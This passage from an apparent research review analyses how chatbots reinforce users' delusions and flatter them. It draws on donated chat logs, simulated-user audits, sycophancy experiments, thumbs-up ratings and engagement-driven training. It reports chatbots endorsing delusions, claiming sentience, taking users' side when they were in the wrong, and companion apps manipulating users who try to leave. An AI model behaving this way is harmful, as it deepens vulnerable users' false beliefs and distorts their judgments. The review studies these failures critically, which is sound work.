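| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 |

These strengths are averages across participants. The baselines are −2.98 for users and −2.57 for chatbots. In a conversation with no delusional messages so far, the average user therefore has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion in the next message, and the average chatbot about 7%.

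### A worked example

The table shows how much a single delusional message from one side adds to the log-odds that each later message is delusional, if neither side sends another in between.

| Pathway | 1st turn after | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot to self | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
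| User to self | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The user's influence on the chatbot has a strength of 5.68, but it decays to 1.25 before the first reply. At 1.25, it raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7% to about 21%. The chatbot's influence on the user starts at less than half that strength but fades more slowly, so it overtakes the user's influence on the chatbot at the third turn.

By then both influences are tiny. An increase of 0.09 would move a user's chance of endorsing a delusion from 4.8% to about 5.3%. The chatbot's influence also overtakes the user's only if both sides have stopped endorsing the delusion. If both endorse it at every turn, the user's influence on the chatbot levels off at about 1.6 and the chatbot's influence on the user at about 0.9, so the chatbot's influence stays smaller. The finding that chatbots have a "longer-lasting" influence on people correctly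 describes the decay rates, but it doesn't mean that their influence is larger overall.

Repeated messages matter far more on the slow pathways, because each new message arrives before the effect of the last has faded. A chatbot's influence on itself is 0.95 after one delusional reply, 1.68 after two in a row, 2.24 after three, and 2.66 after four. After four, its own replies alone would have raised the chance of another delusional reply from 7% to about 52%.

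The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of which side keeps a belief going. The next table assumes a long conversation in which one side, both or neither has endorsed the delusion in every message so far.

| Who has endorsed it throughout | Chance that the user's next message does | Chance that the chatbot's next reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 7% |
| Only the chatbot | 11% | 80% |
| Only the user | 50% | 30% |
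| Both | 70% | 95% |

Each side mostly sustains itself. A chatbot that always agrees raises a committed user's chance of repeating the delusion from about 50% to 70%, but it has much less effect on a user who has shown no sign of the belief. These figures apply the average estimates to an extreme case that few real conversations match.

### Influence in the actual conversations

Mehta and colleagues also calculated how much each pathway contributed, on average, at each message in the logs. The chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.09 log-odds units, which roughly triples the odds of a delusional reply. The user's influence on themselves averaged 0.39, the chatbot's influence on the user 0.38, and the user's influence on the chatbot 0.24. The confidence intervals for these last three overlap, so only the chatbot's influence on itself is clearly larger than the others.

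The chatbot's influence on itself was also the steadiest. In about a quarter of its replies, its own history had made the odds of endorsing the false belief at least seven times higher. Users' own history had that large an effect on them in only 2.8% of their messages. The researchers call the chatbot a "flywheel" because it keeps the belief going after the user gets it started.

Each delusional message from a user had more influence than each one from a chatbot. A user's delusional message adds a total of about 1.6 to the log-odds of delusion across the chatbot's later messages, while a chatbot's adds about 0.9 across the user's. The chatbots' average influence is still higher, mainly because they sent more than twice as many delusional messages (59,822 compared with 27,677). A chatbot that endorsed delusions less often would therefore have had less influence on these users, even if each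 endorsement were just as persuasive.

### The test for a loop

To test whether the chatbot influenced the user, the researchers fitted a reduced version of the model in which the chatbot still echoes the user, but nothing it writes affects what the user writes next. They compared the two versions with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better the full model fits the labels. The chi-square was 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, one for each parameter they had removed. If the reduced model were correct, a value above 7.8 would occur only 5% of the time.

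The reduced model is clearly wrong, but the influence may still be small, because with 180,921 user messages even a slight dependence produces a large chi-square. Including the chatbot's replies raised the probability that the model assigned to the correct label of a user message by about 0.8% on average. The gain may have been larger at important moments, since most user messages contain no delusion and are easy to predict without the replies.

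### Why prediction is not proof of influence

The test relies on Granger causality. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values help predict the other series better than that series' own past values do alone. A falling barometer Granger-causes rain, although the barometer has no effect on the weather. Mehta and colleagues claim causality only in this predictive sense.

The subject of a conversation, like outside events such as lost sleep, can create a false impression that one side is influencing the other. The statistical model has a separate baseline for each participant but not for each conversation, and the same person may ask a chatbot for recipes in the morning and discuss its consciousness at night. A delusional reply then helps predict a delusional user message partly because it indicates what kind of conversation they are having. The user's earlier messages provide some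 of this information, but not all of it.

Errors in the labels make this worse. The classifier caught about 80% of the user messages that human raters considered delusional, and the raters agreed with only 67% of its flags, but the model treats every label as exact. Suppose a user writes "yes, exactly, that's what I thought" about the plot, and the classifier misses it because the message is so short. The chatbot then spells out the plot in three paragraphs, which the classifier flags, and the user's next message repeats it. The model counts this as the chatbot's influence, although the user already held the belief. Random errors usually make a relationship look weaker, but here they can make one appear where none exists, because the chatbot's labels reflect a belief that the user's own labels missed.

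The same problems affect estimates of the chatbot's influence on itself. If a user's saved settings tell the chatbot to play an awakened spirit, those settings may cause every reply to endorse a delusion. The researchers cannot see the settings, so the model would attribute the pattern to the influence of the chatbot's earlier replies.

The model also does not account for corrections. A reply that firmly disputes the plot counts as zero, the same as a reply about the weather. The estimates therefore do not show whether a challenge would have slowed the user down, or how long its effect would have lasted.

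Finally, all 19 donors had come to harm, so the result describes how severe episodes continued but cannot show how often a delusional reply starts one.

### Would the delusion have developed anyway?

The rival, user-driven account holds that the delusion would have grown whatever the chatbot replied. The reduced model is a narrow mathematical version of this account because it requires the user's earlier messages to account for everything the chatbot's replies seem to explain. Someone who holds this view could accept the chi-square of 2,988 and still argue that an illness was developing outside the chat and showed up in both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Nothing in the logs rules this out. The clinical paper *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established a causal relationship.

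An encouraging reply also doesn't prove that the user ended up worse off than they would have with a better one. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative, often doesn't work. If a firm correction would have left the user just as convinced, the chatbot's agreement made little difference, even though it was a bad reply.

The main argument against the rival view is that a chatbot responds to the user. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin contrasts chatbots with the radios and satellites that featured in older delusions, because a chatbot shows signs of empathy and reinforces what the user believes. This explains how a chatbot could plausibly influence a user's beliefs, but it doesn't measure that influence.

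The two views are also more compatible than they look. Many people have odd beliefs that never harm them. A delusion becomes a clinical problem largely because of how convinced and preoccupied the person is, and how much it distresses them. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could turn a harmless idea into a serious one by keeping it in the conversation, even if the idea was the user's own. They cannot test this with their labels, because a user who repeats a claim twenty times may be no more certain of it than one who makes it twice.

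Model changes could provide a better test. OpenAI decides when to release or withdraw a model, so if users' endorsements fell soon after a switch to a less agreeable model, illness outside the chat would be a less likely explanation. But with only 19 people, few may have been in the middle of an episode when the model changed.

### Do chatbots really follow their own earlier replies?

Researchers can test by experiment how a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones, because no vulnerable person has to take part. They can change the earlier replies in a conversation and see what the chatbot writes next.

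Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, came closest to this. They had a language model play vulnerable users in conversations with nine chatbots, and another model rated each reply for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. In each conversation, they replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer version and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unedited copy of the same conversation, with no clear sign that the difference was fading.

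Because the researchers changed only one reply, the result is evidence of cause and effect. The effect also did not fade, which fits the slow decay in the donated logs. However, the simulated user could also respond differently to the safer reply, so some of the effect may have come from the user's replies. The safer reply helped, but the effect was small for a conversation that had already reached 7 out of 10, and it did not undo what had come before.

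In a second experiment, the team replaced the user's message just before the concerning reply with a calmer version. Judging by the test statistics, this had a much stronger effect on the next reply than editing the chatbot's reply did (38.3 compared with 9.3). This result, too, resembles the estimates from the donated logs, in which users have a sharp and immediate influence on the chatbot.

Self-consistency may not be the only reason chatbots get worse in long conversations. The share of earlier replies that already show the behaviour in question usually grows with the length of the conversation. When the replay test *DelusionEval* held that share constant, every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of romantic or friendly attachment by about 6. Length alone therefore seems to make models less cautious, and it could account for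 some of what looks like self-consistency in the donated logs.

Models also differ greatly in how far they follow a bad example. Like Anthropic's stress test, *DelusionEval* starts from another model's bad replies. It uses passages where the original chatbot showed the behaviour most clearly.

| Model | Replies that endorse a delusion |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% |
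| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% |

The first row is a poor point of comparison. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet the rate fell from 85.4% to 36.7% when it answered again, partly because the researchers had picked out its worst moments. The missing memory notes and settings may also have contributed. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, since both received the same histories. GPT-5.4 almost never continued the delusion, although it still used mystical themes such as awakening in 41% of replies to the passages chosen for those themes. So the flywheel is not inevitable in language models. The estimate of 1.09 mainly describes GPT-4o, and a newer model's could be much lower.

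A chatbot can also break with its own history after weeks of going along with the user. The models in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* all received the same 30-day script, so differences between their replies could not come from the user. The researchers recorded when each model began to treat the messages as possible symptoms. Their results fell into four broad groups:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3 and immediately advised the user to stop talking to it, which the researchers consider premature.
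- The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem in the first two weeks but never suggested a break from the chatbot.
- Several models, including GPT-4o, recognised it only after three weeks or more. Claude Opus 4.1 changed almost overnight, on day 21.
- Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did.

The overnight change is hard to explain if a chatbot's past replies simply accumulate and dominate. Perhaps the user's messages had become so alarming that they outweighed three weeks of agreement. There was only one conversation per model, so the exact day of the change may be partly due to chance.

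Consistency can also help users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) was an early test that used scripted conversations of 12 turns. In one case, a chatbot that had directed the user to professional help kept doing so as the delusion grew, and finally urged them to call emergency services. The Claude 4.5 models behaved similarly over the 30 days, and rarely returned to their earlier responses once they had recognised the symptoms.

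How far a chatbot has accepted a user's false beliefs seems to matter more than how warmly it writes. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) paired simulated conversations in which the user was equally distressed but had a delusion in only one. When the delusion was present, some models were less likely to direct the user to help, by a factor of up to 4.5. This failure tracked the chatbot's growing acceptance of the user's premises, not its sympathy for their feelings. The choice of model again made the largest difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, while three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%.

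### Escalation with simulated users

Other simulations follow both the user and the chatbot as a conversation develops. Across the 810 conversations that Weilnhammer and colleagues ran, concern about the chatbot's replies rose from turn to turn, most steeply when the simulated user was prone to mania or psychosis. The researchers found four patterns across the conversations: the risk stayed low, rose gradually, jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell.

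The rise does not show that the chatbots drove the escalation, because the model playing the user was instructed to look for a safety failure while staying in character. It kept pressing the chatbot, and the conversation ended once it classified the attempt as successful. The differences between chatbots are more informative, since they suggest that a persistent user was not enough to make every chatbot escalate. With the same kinds of users, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 out of 10, barely above the minimum, while GPT-5 averaged 3.02 and Grok 4 scored highest.

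In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) also looked at the user's side. They had a small OpenAI model imitate real Reddit users, based on five posts from each. One group of users had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and a comparison group had posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. Each simulated user chatted with a chatbot for 34 turns, and a classifier gave every turn a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1.

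With GPT-5 as the chatbot, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn in the first group and fell by 0.013 in the comparison group. The researchers then repeated the conversations, but told the chatbot the user's current score before each reply. The first group's score now fell by 0.019 per turn instead of rising. Chatbots given the score stopped building on the user's ideas and moved towards neutral questions or support that did not confirm those ideas.

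The reversal is the most useful result, because the simulated users were the same and only the chatbot's information had changed. The original rise is harder to interpret. No simulated user wrote alone or to a neutral partner, so a model imitating a paranoid writer might have drifted the same way whatever the chatbot said. The score may also track the topic as much as the belief, because the researchers trained the classifier to tell posts in the first set of forums from posts in the second. If so, a chatbot could lower the score by changing the subject, even if the user's belief stayed the same.

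Telling a chatbot about the user's state may also work less well in other settings. Aquilina and colleagues found that models still confirmed delusions when asked to assess the user's distress. They did so less often when asked to look for a delusion and then plan a suitable reply. But the models most likely to confirm delusions were also unreliable at spotting them.

### The product and the timing

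Most of these experiments used an API, the programming interface for developers, while ordinary users type into an app or website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns, half with GPT-4o and half with GPT-5, and split each half between the API and the ChatGPT website. Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote the user's messages, starting from 14 prompts about conspiracies, psychosis or pseudoscience. Research assistants copied the messages into the website by hand and graded the replies.

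GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. An API test can therefore make a product look more or less dangerous than it is. Results also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour through the API, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name.

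On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. The two models referred users to help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. This difference disappears when referrals are averaged over the whole conversation. A chatbot that suggests help early and then stops may make the user think the danger has passed, just as the delusion is growing.

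Each condition had only 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The two graders also agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours). The large differences are more believable because they appeared whether people or a language model did the grading.

### What simulated users cannot show

All these experiments pair a real chatbot with a simulated user. They therefore provide good evidence about two of the four pathways, the user's influence on the chatbot and the chatbot's influence on itself. Because a simulated user has no belief for the chatbot to strengthen, they provide very little evidence about the chatbot's influence on the user, which is what the lawsuits and the rival view are about.

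Realistic wording does not solve this. Clinicians who read exchanges from the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues rated them 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. These ratings show that the messages resemble what a patient might write, but not that a patient would have written the same thing after the same reply. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) urges caution about testing chatbots with simulated users because researchers have already found flaws in using them for social science. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate their simulated user against real conversations.

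A simulated user also lacks most of what might end or worsen a real episode, such as lost sleep, a relative who doubts the story, or boredom. Its conversations last 10 or 34 turns and take a few minutes, while the longest conversation in the donated logs ran to more than 5,000 messages. In one test by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting with ChatGPT as it described riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital.

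## Do users reward replies that validate or disempower them?

Claude's users can rate its replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and potentially disempowering conversations were rated better than average. These ratings can show whether people like having a false belief confirmed or a decision made for them, which simulated users cannot show because they have nothing at stake. Experiments also find that people rate a chatbot more highly when it takes their side than when it tells them they are wrong. It is much less clear whether they would still approve after living with the results.

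### Ratings of potentially disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs up, a share called the positivity rate. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and also for those with the same potential to distort value judgments or actions. These differences from the overall rate can be at most about 20 percentage points, because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

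The researchers reason that if users noticed disempowerment potential and disliked it, the ratings would reflect this. This reasoning is fair, and it supports the modest conclusion that users do not generally give such conversations lower ratings. It doesn't show that they like the distortion itself, because the baseline includes conversations in which Claude misunderstood the question, refused to help or wrote code that didn't run. Someone who asks Claude for a break-up message and gets one may rate the conversation well because Claude did what they asked.

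Differences in topic probably don't explain the result. Sharma and colleagues considered adjusting for topic but found the same pattern in every area, so failed coding requests alone can't explain it. But conversations about relationships also include refusals and misunderstandings, so the comparison is still partly between users who got an answer and users who didn't.

Timing could explain a little more. The positivity rate rose from about 73% in December 2024 to nearly 84% in October 2025, while disempowerment potential also became more common, especially after May. More of the flagged conversations therefore come from months when ratings were higher overall. Positivity averaged 77.8% through May and 82.9% afterwards. If flagged conversations were twice as common in the later period, timing alone would give them a positivity rate of 80.7%, about one point above the baseline. Comparing conversations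 from the same month would remove this effect.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at whether topics became more popular in months when they had more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health, 0.83 for personal relationships, and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are very weak evidence about what users want. Disempowerment potential was rising over the period, so growing topics would tend to show a positive correlation and shrinking topics a negative one. The researchers add that the correlation could be positive even if users disliked disempowerment in every area, as long as they disliked it less in some areas than others.

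### Approval before and after regret

In conversations with signs that the harm had already happened, ratings were still more positive than the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs, but much less positive than the baseline when they had acted or made judgments against their own values.

The obvious explanation is that people rate a reply before they know its consequences. Someone who asks Claude for a message to an estranged brother may be delighted with the draft and click thumbs up before sending it and seeing how he reacts. A user who takes every passing car as proof of police surveillance may never find out that a reply supporting this belief was wrong. Anthropic describes a core part of the problem as the difference between how users see these exchanges at the time and how they experience them afterwards.

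The explanation is plausible, but much of the split follows from the definitions alone. A case counts as actualized action distortion only if the user expressed regret or second thoughts, and such users are likely to give a thumbs down.

For false beliefs, the bias is toward positive ratings instead. The signs that a user had adopted one included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and "thank you for saving the day Claude", and people who write this are likely to click thumbs up. The split therefore shows that users who regret a conversation rate it badly and users who are grateful for one rate it well, which would be true of almost any product. To find out how often approval turns into regret, researchers would have to follow users who approved of a reply and ask them about it later.

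### What a thumbs up leaves out

Users who rate conversations are unusual. By November 2025, about 5% of rated conversations had mild reality distortion potential, compared with 1.7% of conversations in Anthropic's general sample in December.

Ratings could differ simply because of who chooses to rate. Suppose 70% of users are pleased with their conversation, whether or not it has disempowerment potential. If pleased and displeased users are equally likely to rate it, the positivity rate is 70%. But if pleased users are twice as likely to rate when Claude has taken their side, perhaps because they feel grateful, the rate for those conversations rises to 82%, even though users are no happier with them than with any others.

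It is also unclear what a rating refers to. The user clicks a button under one reply, but the classifier grades the conversation leading up to it, and Sharma and colleagues treat the rating as applying to the whole conversation. Claude might first tell the user from the lunch example that their colleagues probably just forgot them. If the user objects, Claude concedes that there may be a plot, and the user then clicks thumbs up, the rating may be for the concession, the sympathy that came with it, or a useful suggestion about what to say on Monday.

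For the same reason, the data cannot show how approval changes during a conversation. Users might like the first confirmation of a suspicion and grow uneasy by the tenth, or they might appreciate confirmation more as the story grows. Anthropic could learn more by grading the rated reply separately from the turns before it. It could then test whether users approve more often when the assistant gives in to them than when it keeps its position at the same point in a similar conversation.

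The most important comparison is still missing, because nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. They might have liked it just as much, in which case the high ratings would not be evidence that people want to be disempowered.

### Experiments with agreeable and critical chatbots

Experiments can make this comparison by giving different people different replies to the same kind of problem. The best known are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), which studies "social sycophancy", meaning affirmation of users' actions and self-image as well as their factual claims.

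The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed a user's actions. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. Among replies that clearly took a position, 39% of the human replies and about 86% of the models' replies endorsed the user's actions. The researchers also tested 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors were supposed to take it home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

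The first experiment used four such disputes. Each of 804 participants imagined being the person in one of them and read either GPT-4o's original answer, which took their side, or a version rewritten to agree with the Reddit verdict against them. In the second experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Both experiments assigned participants to a version at random.

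The table shows how the average answers of people with the agreeable chatbot differed from those of people with the critical one.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
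| Trust in its morality | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

These results are much better evidence that people approve of agreement itself than the thumbs data is. They also show that agreement has a downside, since the people who liked their chatbot more were less inclined to repair the relationship. This may be because the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person and their perspective less often.

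However, the preference is fairly mild. In the second experiment, the difference was 0.46 points on the seven-point quality scale. If that is a 9% increase, even the chatbot that called people's behaviour unjustified averaged about 5 out of 7. Each participant encountered only one chatbot, so none of them chose between the two. They also only predicted whether they would come back. Real behaviour might differ in either direction.

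A bigger weakness is that the experiments include no neutral chatbot. They compare one that takes the user's side with one that takes the opposite side, so the gap could come from people liking agreement, disliking criticism, or both. A balanced reply might have been as popular as the agreeable one.

In the second experiment, users may also have rated the critical chatbot lower because its criticism was unfair. It had instructions to find fault whatever the user told it, and some users had presumably done nothing wrong. The first experiment is more informative because Reddit readers had already judged the behaviour to be wrong, and participants still gave higher ratings to the reply that excused it. But those participants were only imagining themselves in a stranger's quarrel, which is weaker evidence of how people respond to replies about their own.

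A later experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, included the missing comparison. Jason Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on the study, that 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking more fully. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one.

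This result comes from a separate study with different measures, and it supports Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer agreement to challenge. The result for the ordinary model has two possible explanations. Ordinary chatbots may already validate users so much that further instructions make little difference. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as their agreeable chatbot did. Alternatively, people may be content with any chatbot that doesn't challenge them, in which case developers could remove much of the flattery without losing users. Testing a fourth chatbot that was friendly but took no side would help to decide between these explanations.

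In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. Some had the casual, intimate style of a close friend, and others sounded like a machine. Agreement made less difference to whether people would return when the replies were friendly. A chatbot may therefore be able to disagree without driving people away if it does so warmly.

People may also fail to notice that a chatbot is flattering them. Participants who used the agreeable chatbot described it as "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as those who used the critical one. They may have approved of what they took to be an impartial opinion in their favour. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences could change if people could see the flattery, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

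Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) expanded the work to three experiments with 2,405 people in a version published in *Science* under the same title. They report that even one interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Jason Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, adds that on one exploratory measure, the share of people who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. None of these experiments tested delusions or severe distress. For the study of people's own conflicts, the researchers chose fairly minor ones to avoid upsetting anyone.

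### Is a longer conversation a sign of approval?

Users can also reward a chatbot by continuing the conversation. Moore and colleagues found that conversations in the donated logs went on more than twice as long after romantic messages from either side as after other messages. Conversations also continued longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told the user their ideas had great significance.

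They fitted a separate regression for each of their labels, with every message as a data point:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (label present) + β₂ × (fraction completed) + error

The fraction completed is the message's position in the conversation, so it is 0.5 halfway through. The ratio e^β₁ is the number of messages remaining after a message with the label, divided by the number remaining after one without it at the same fraction completed. For romantic messages, this ratio was above 2.

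The method mostly measures how long the whole conversation was, rather than what happens after a romantic message. If a conversation has L messages and a fraction f of them have gone by, L × (1 − f) remain. Two messages at the same relative position have the same f, so any difference in the number of messages remaining must come from L. The finding is therefore close to the simpler one that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations.

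This could happen even if romance doesn't prolong conversations. Suppose a user has one 400-message conversation with a romantic character, in which 40% of the messages are romantic, and four 100-message conversations about work, with no romance. At any relative position, the regression would estimate about 2.4 times as many messages remaining after a romantic message as after other messages. Yet the romantic conversation might have been just as long if the character had been only a friend.

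Differences between people could have the same effect, because the regression does not adjust for who is writing. One participant's typical conversation had 6 messages and another's had 196. If people who write very long conversations are also more likely to fall in love with a chatbot, romance will appear to keep people talking. The researchers allowed for repeated messages from the same person in their margins of error, but this doesn't remove the bias from the estimate. They acknowledge that romance and claims of sentience could either promote heavy use or result from it.

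A better test would measure how likely the user is to stop after each chatbot reply, and compare replies with and without romance at a similar stage of the same conversation. Even if romantic replies did make users stay, that would not show that users approved of them. Many participants feared losing "their" chatbot, which is a strong reason to keep an old conversation going whether or not they are enjoying it. Moore and colleagues also cite research that found companion apps using emotional manipulation when users tried to leave.

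People in Hall and Hart's experiment wrote more to the chatbot they liked less, which is another reason for caution about treating long conversations as a sign of approval. A long exchange can also mean that someone is absorbed, arguing, anxious or unable to stop. Some of the longest conversations in this research are in the 19 donated histories, which all come from people who were harmed, by their own account or their family's.

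### Could people be right to approve?

Some users may like these replies for reasons they would stand by later, and the thumbs data doesn't rule this out. A person who asks Claude to settle a question may be exhausted and want relief from the decision more than the best answer. Someone who has spent years doubting themselves may benefit from hearing that they were right to be angry.

The best evidence for this view comes from interviews. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and June 2025, participants kept diaries, and researchers interviewed them and observed them at home and at work. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, by which the researchers mean the ability to act meaningfully on the world. They felt better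 able to finish tasks, think clearly, manage their emotions, deal with others and, less often, find their way through institutions.

These gains mattered more to them than accuracy. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A medical student who had received a made-up investment figure was equally unmoved, telling the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

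Some of the benefits that people described resemble conversations that Sharma and colleagues would flag. One woman connected her use of AI with leaving an unfaithful boyfriend, and another with getting her manager fired. A musician valued the chatbot's reminders of her good qualities and felt that it gave people the reassurance they need. The women felt more in control of their lives, but a classifier given only the transcripts might detect a chatbot confidently judging people who weren't there to defend themselves, and a user accepting those judgments.

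Beacock and colleagues stress that feeling more capable is different from being more capable. They could not check whether the boyfriend had been unfaithful or whether the musician's career improved. Participants also had doubts, and one worried that he was "getting dumb" after he had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Neither the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots nor a second randomised trial that Sharma and colleagues cite found a clear long-term benefit for wellbeing, so people can value a chatbot for months without being measurably better off.

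The study also included only people who already used chatbots daily, so it provides little evidence about those who tried one, felt worse and gave up. Several of the researchers work for Google, which has its own chatbot. These are reasons to doubt how common the gains are, but the participants' accounts may still help explain why people keep coming back.

People whose lives were unstable, for instance because they lacked money, secure housing or supportive friends, perceived the largest benefits. They also brought more sensitive problems to chatbots and set fewer limits on how they used them. One woman with several jobs, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, relied on a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and adviser. Such people may have the most to gain from help that is always available. In the Claude data, however, vulnerable users were also more likely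 to have conversations with disempowerment potential, so people who feel they benefit greatly may still be at high risk.

A second rating a month later would help separate lasting benefit from momentary relief. If people were still glad they had sent the message Claude wrote or followed its advice, the case for treating their approval as a mistake would be much weaker. Delayed ratings would work less well for false beliefs, because a user still convinced of a plot would probably still be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it.

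## Can user approval train chatbots to escalate?

If users approve of having their beliefs confirmed, their approval could change the chatbot as well as the conversation. The argument for this kind of demand-driven escalation has four steps:

1. Users approve of replies that validate them.
2. The developer uses their approval in training.
3. The next version of the chatbot validates more.
4. Users who want validation stay and keep rating, while others leave, so the next round of ratings favours validation even more.

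The last step changes the users themselves, so the chatbot's level of agreement could keep rising from one version to the next. Without that step, it might settle at whatever level its users like.

### Do raters favour validation?

Claude's thumbs data and several experiments suggest that people like replies that take their side. But developers also train chatbots on direct comparisons, where a person picks the best of two or more replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of these choices. They used a language model to grade each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid.

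| Collection | Who chose | Preferred reply validated more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that chatbots do not simply learn to flatter from human preferences.

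The averages are less reassuring for emotional conversations. When users made invalid claims about morality or other people, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, it also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters most resemble people who rate Claude or ChatGPT, because they are ordinary users judging replies in an open setting.

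Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest a possible reason in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the rater also wrote the message, because the rater may share the mistake in it. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the message. The paper does not test the conjecture, and the three collections differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show whether it is right.

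### How approval enters training

OpenAI uses thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply its behavioural guidelines, according to its spring 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The evidence for Claude is less direct. Sharma and colleagues warn about what could happen if a developer trained a preference model on thumbs data, but do not report that Anthropic did so.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the process in more detail for a social chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team developed 15 versions, aiming to increase engagement. They trained small models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team used these predictions to help choose which replies to train on, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They call the best way to do that an open question.

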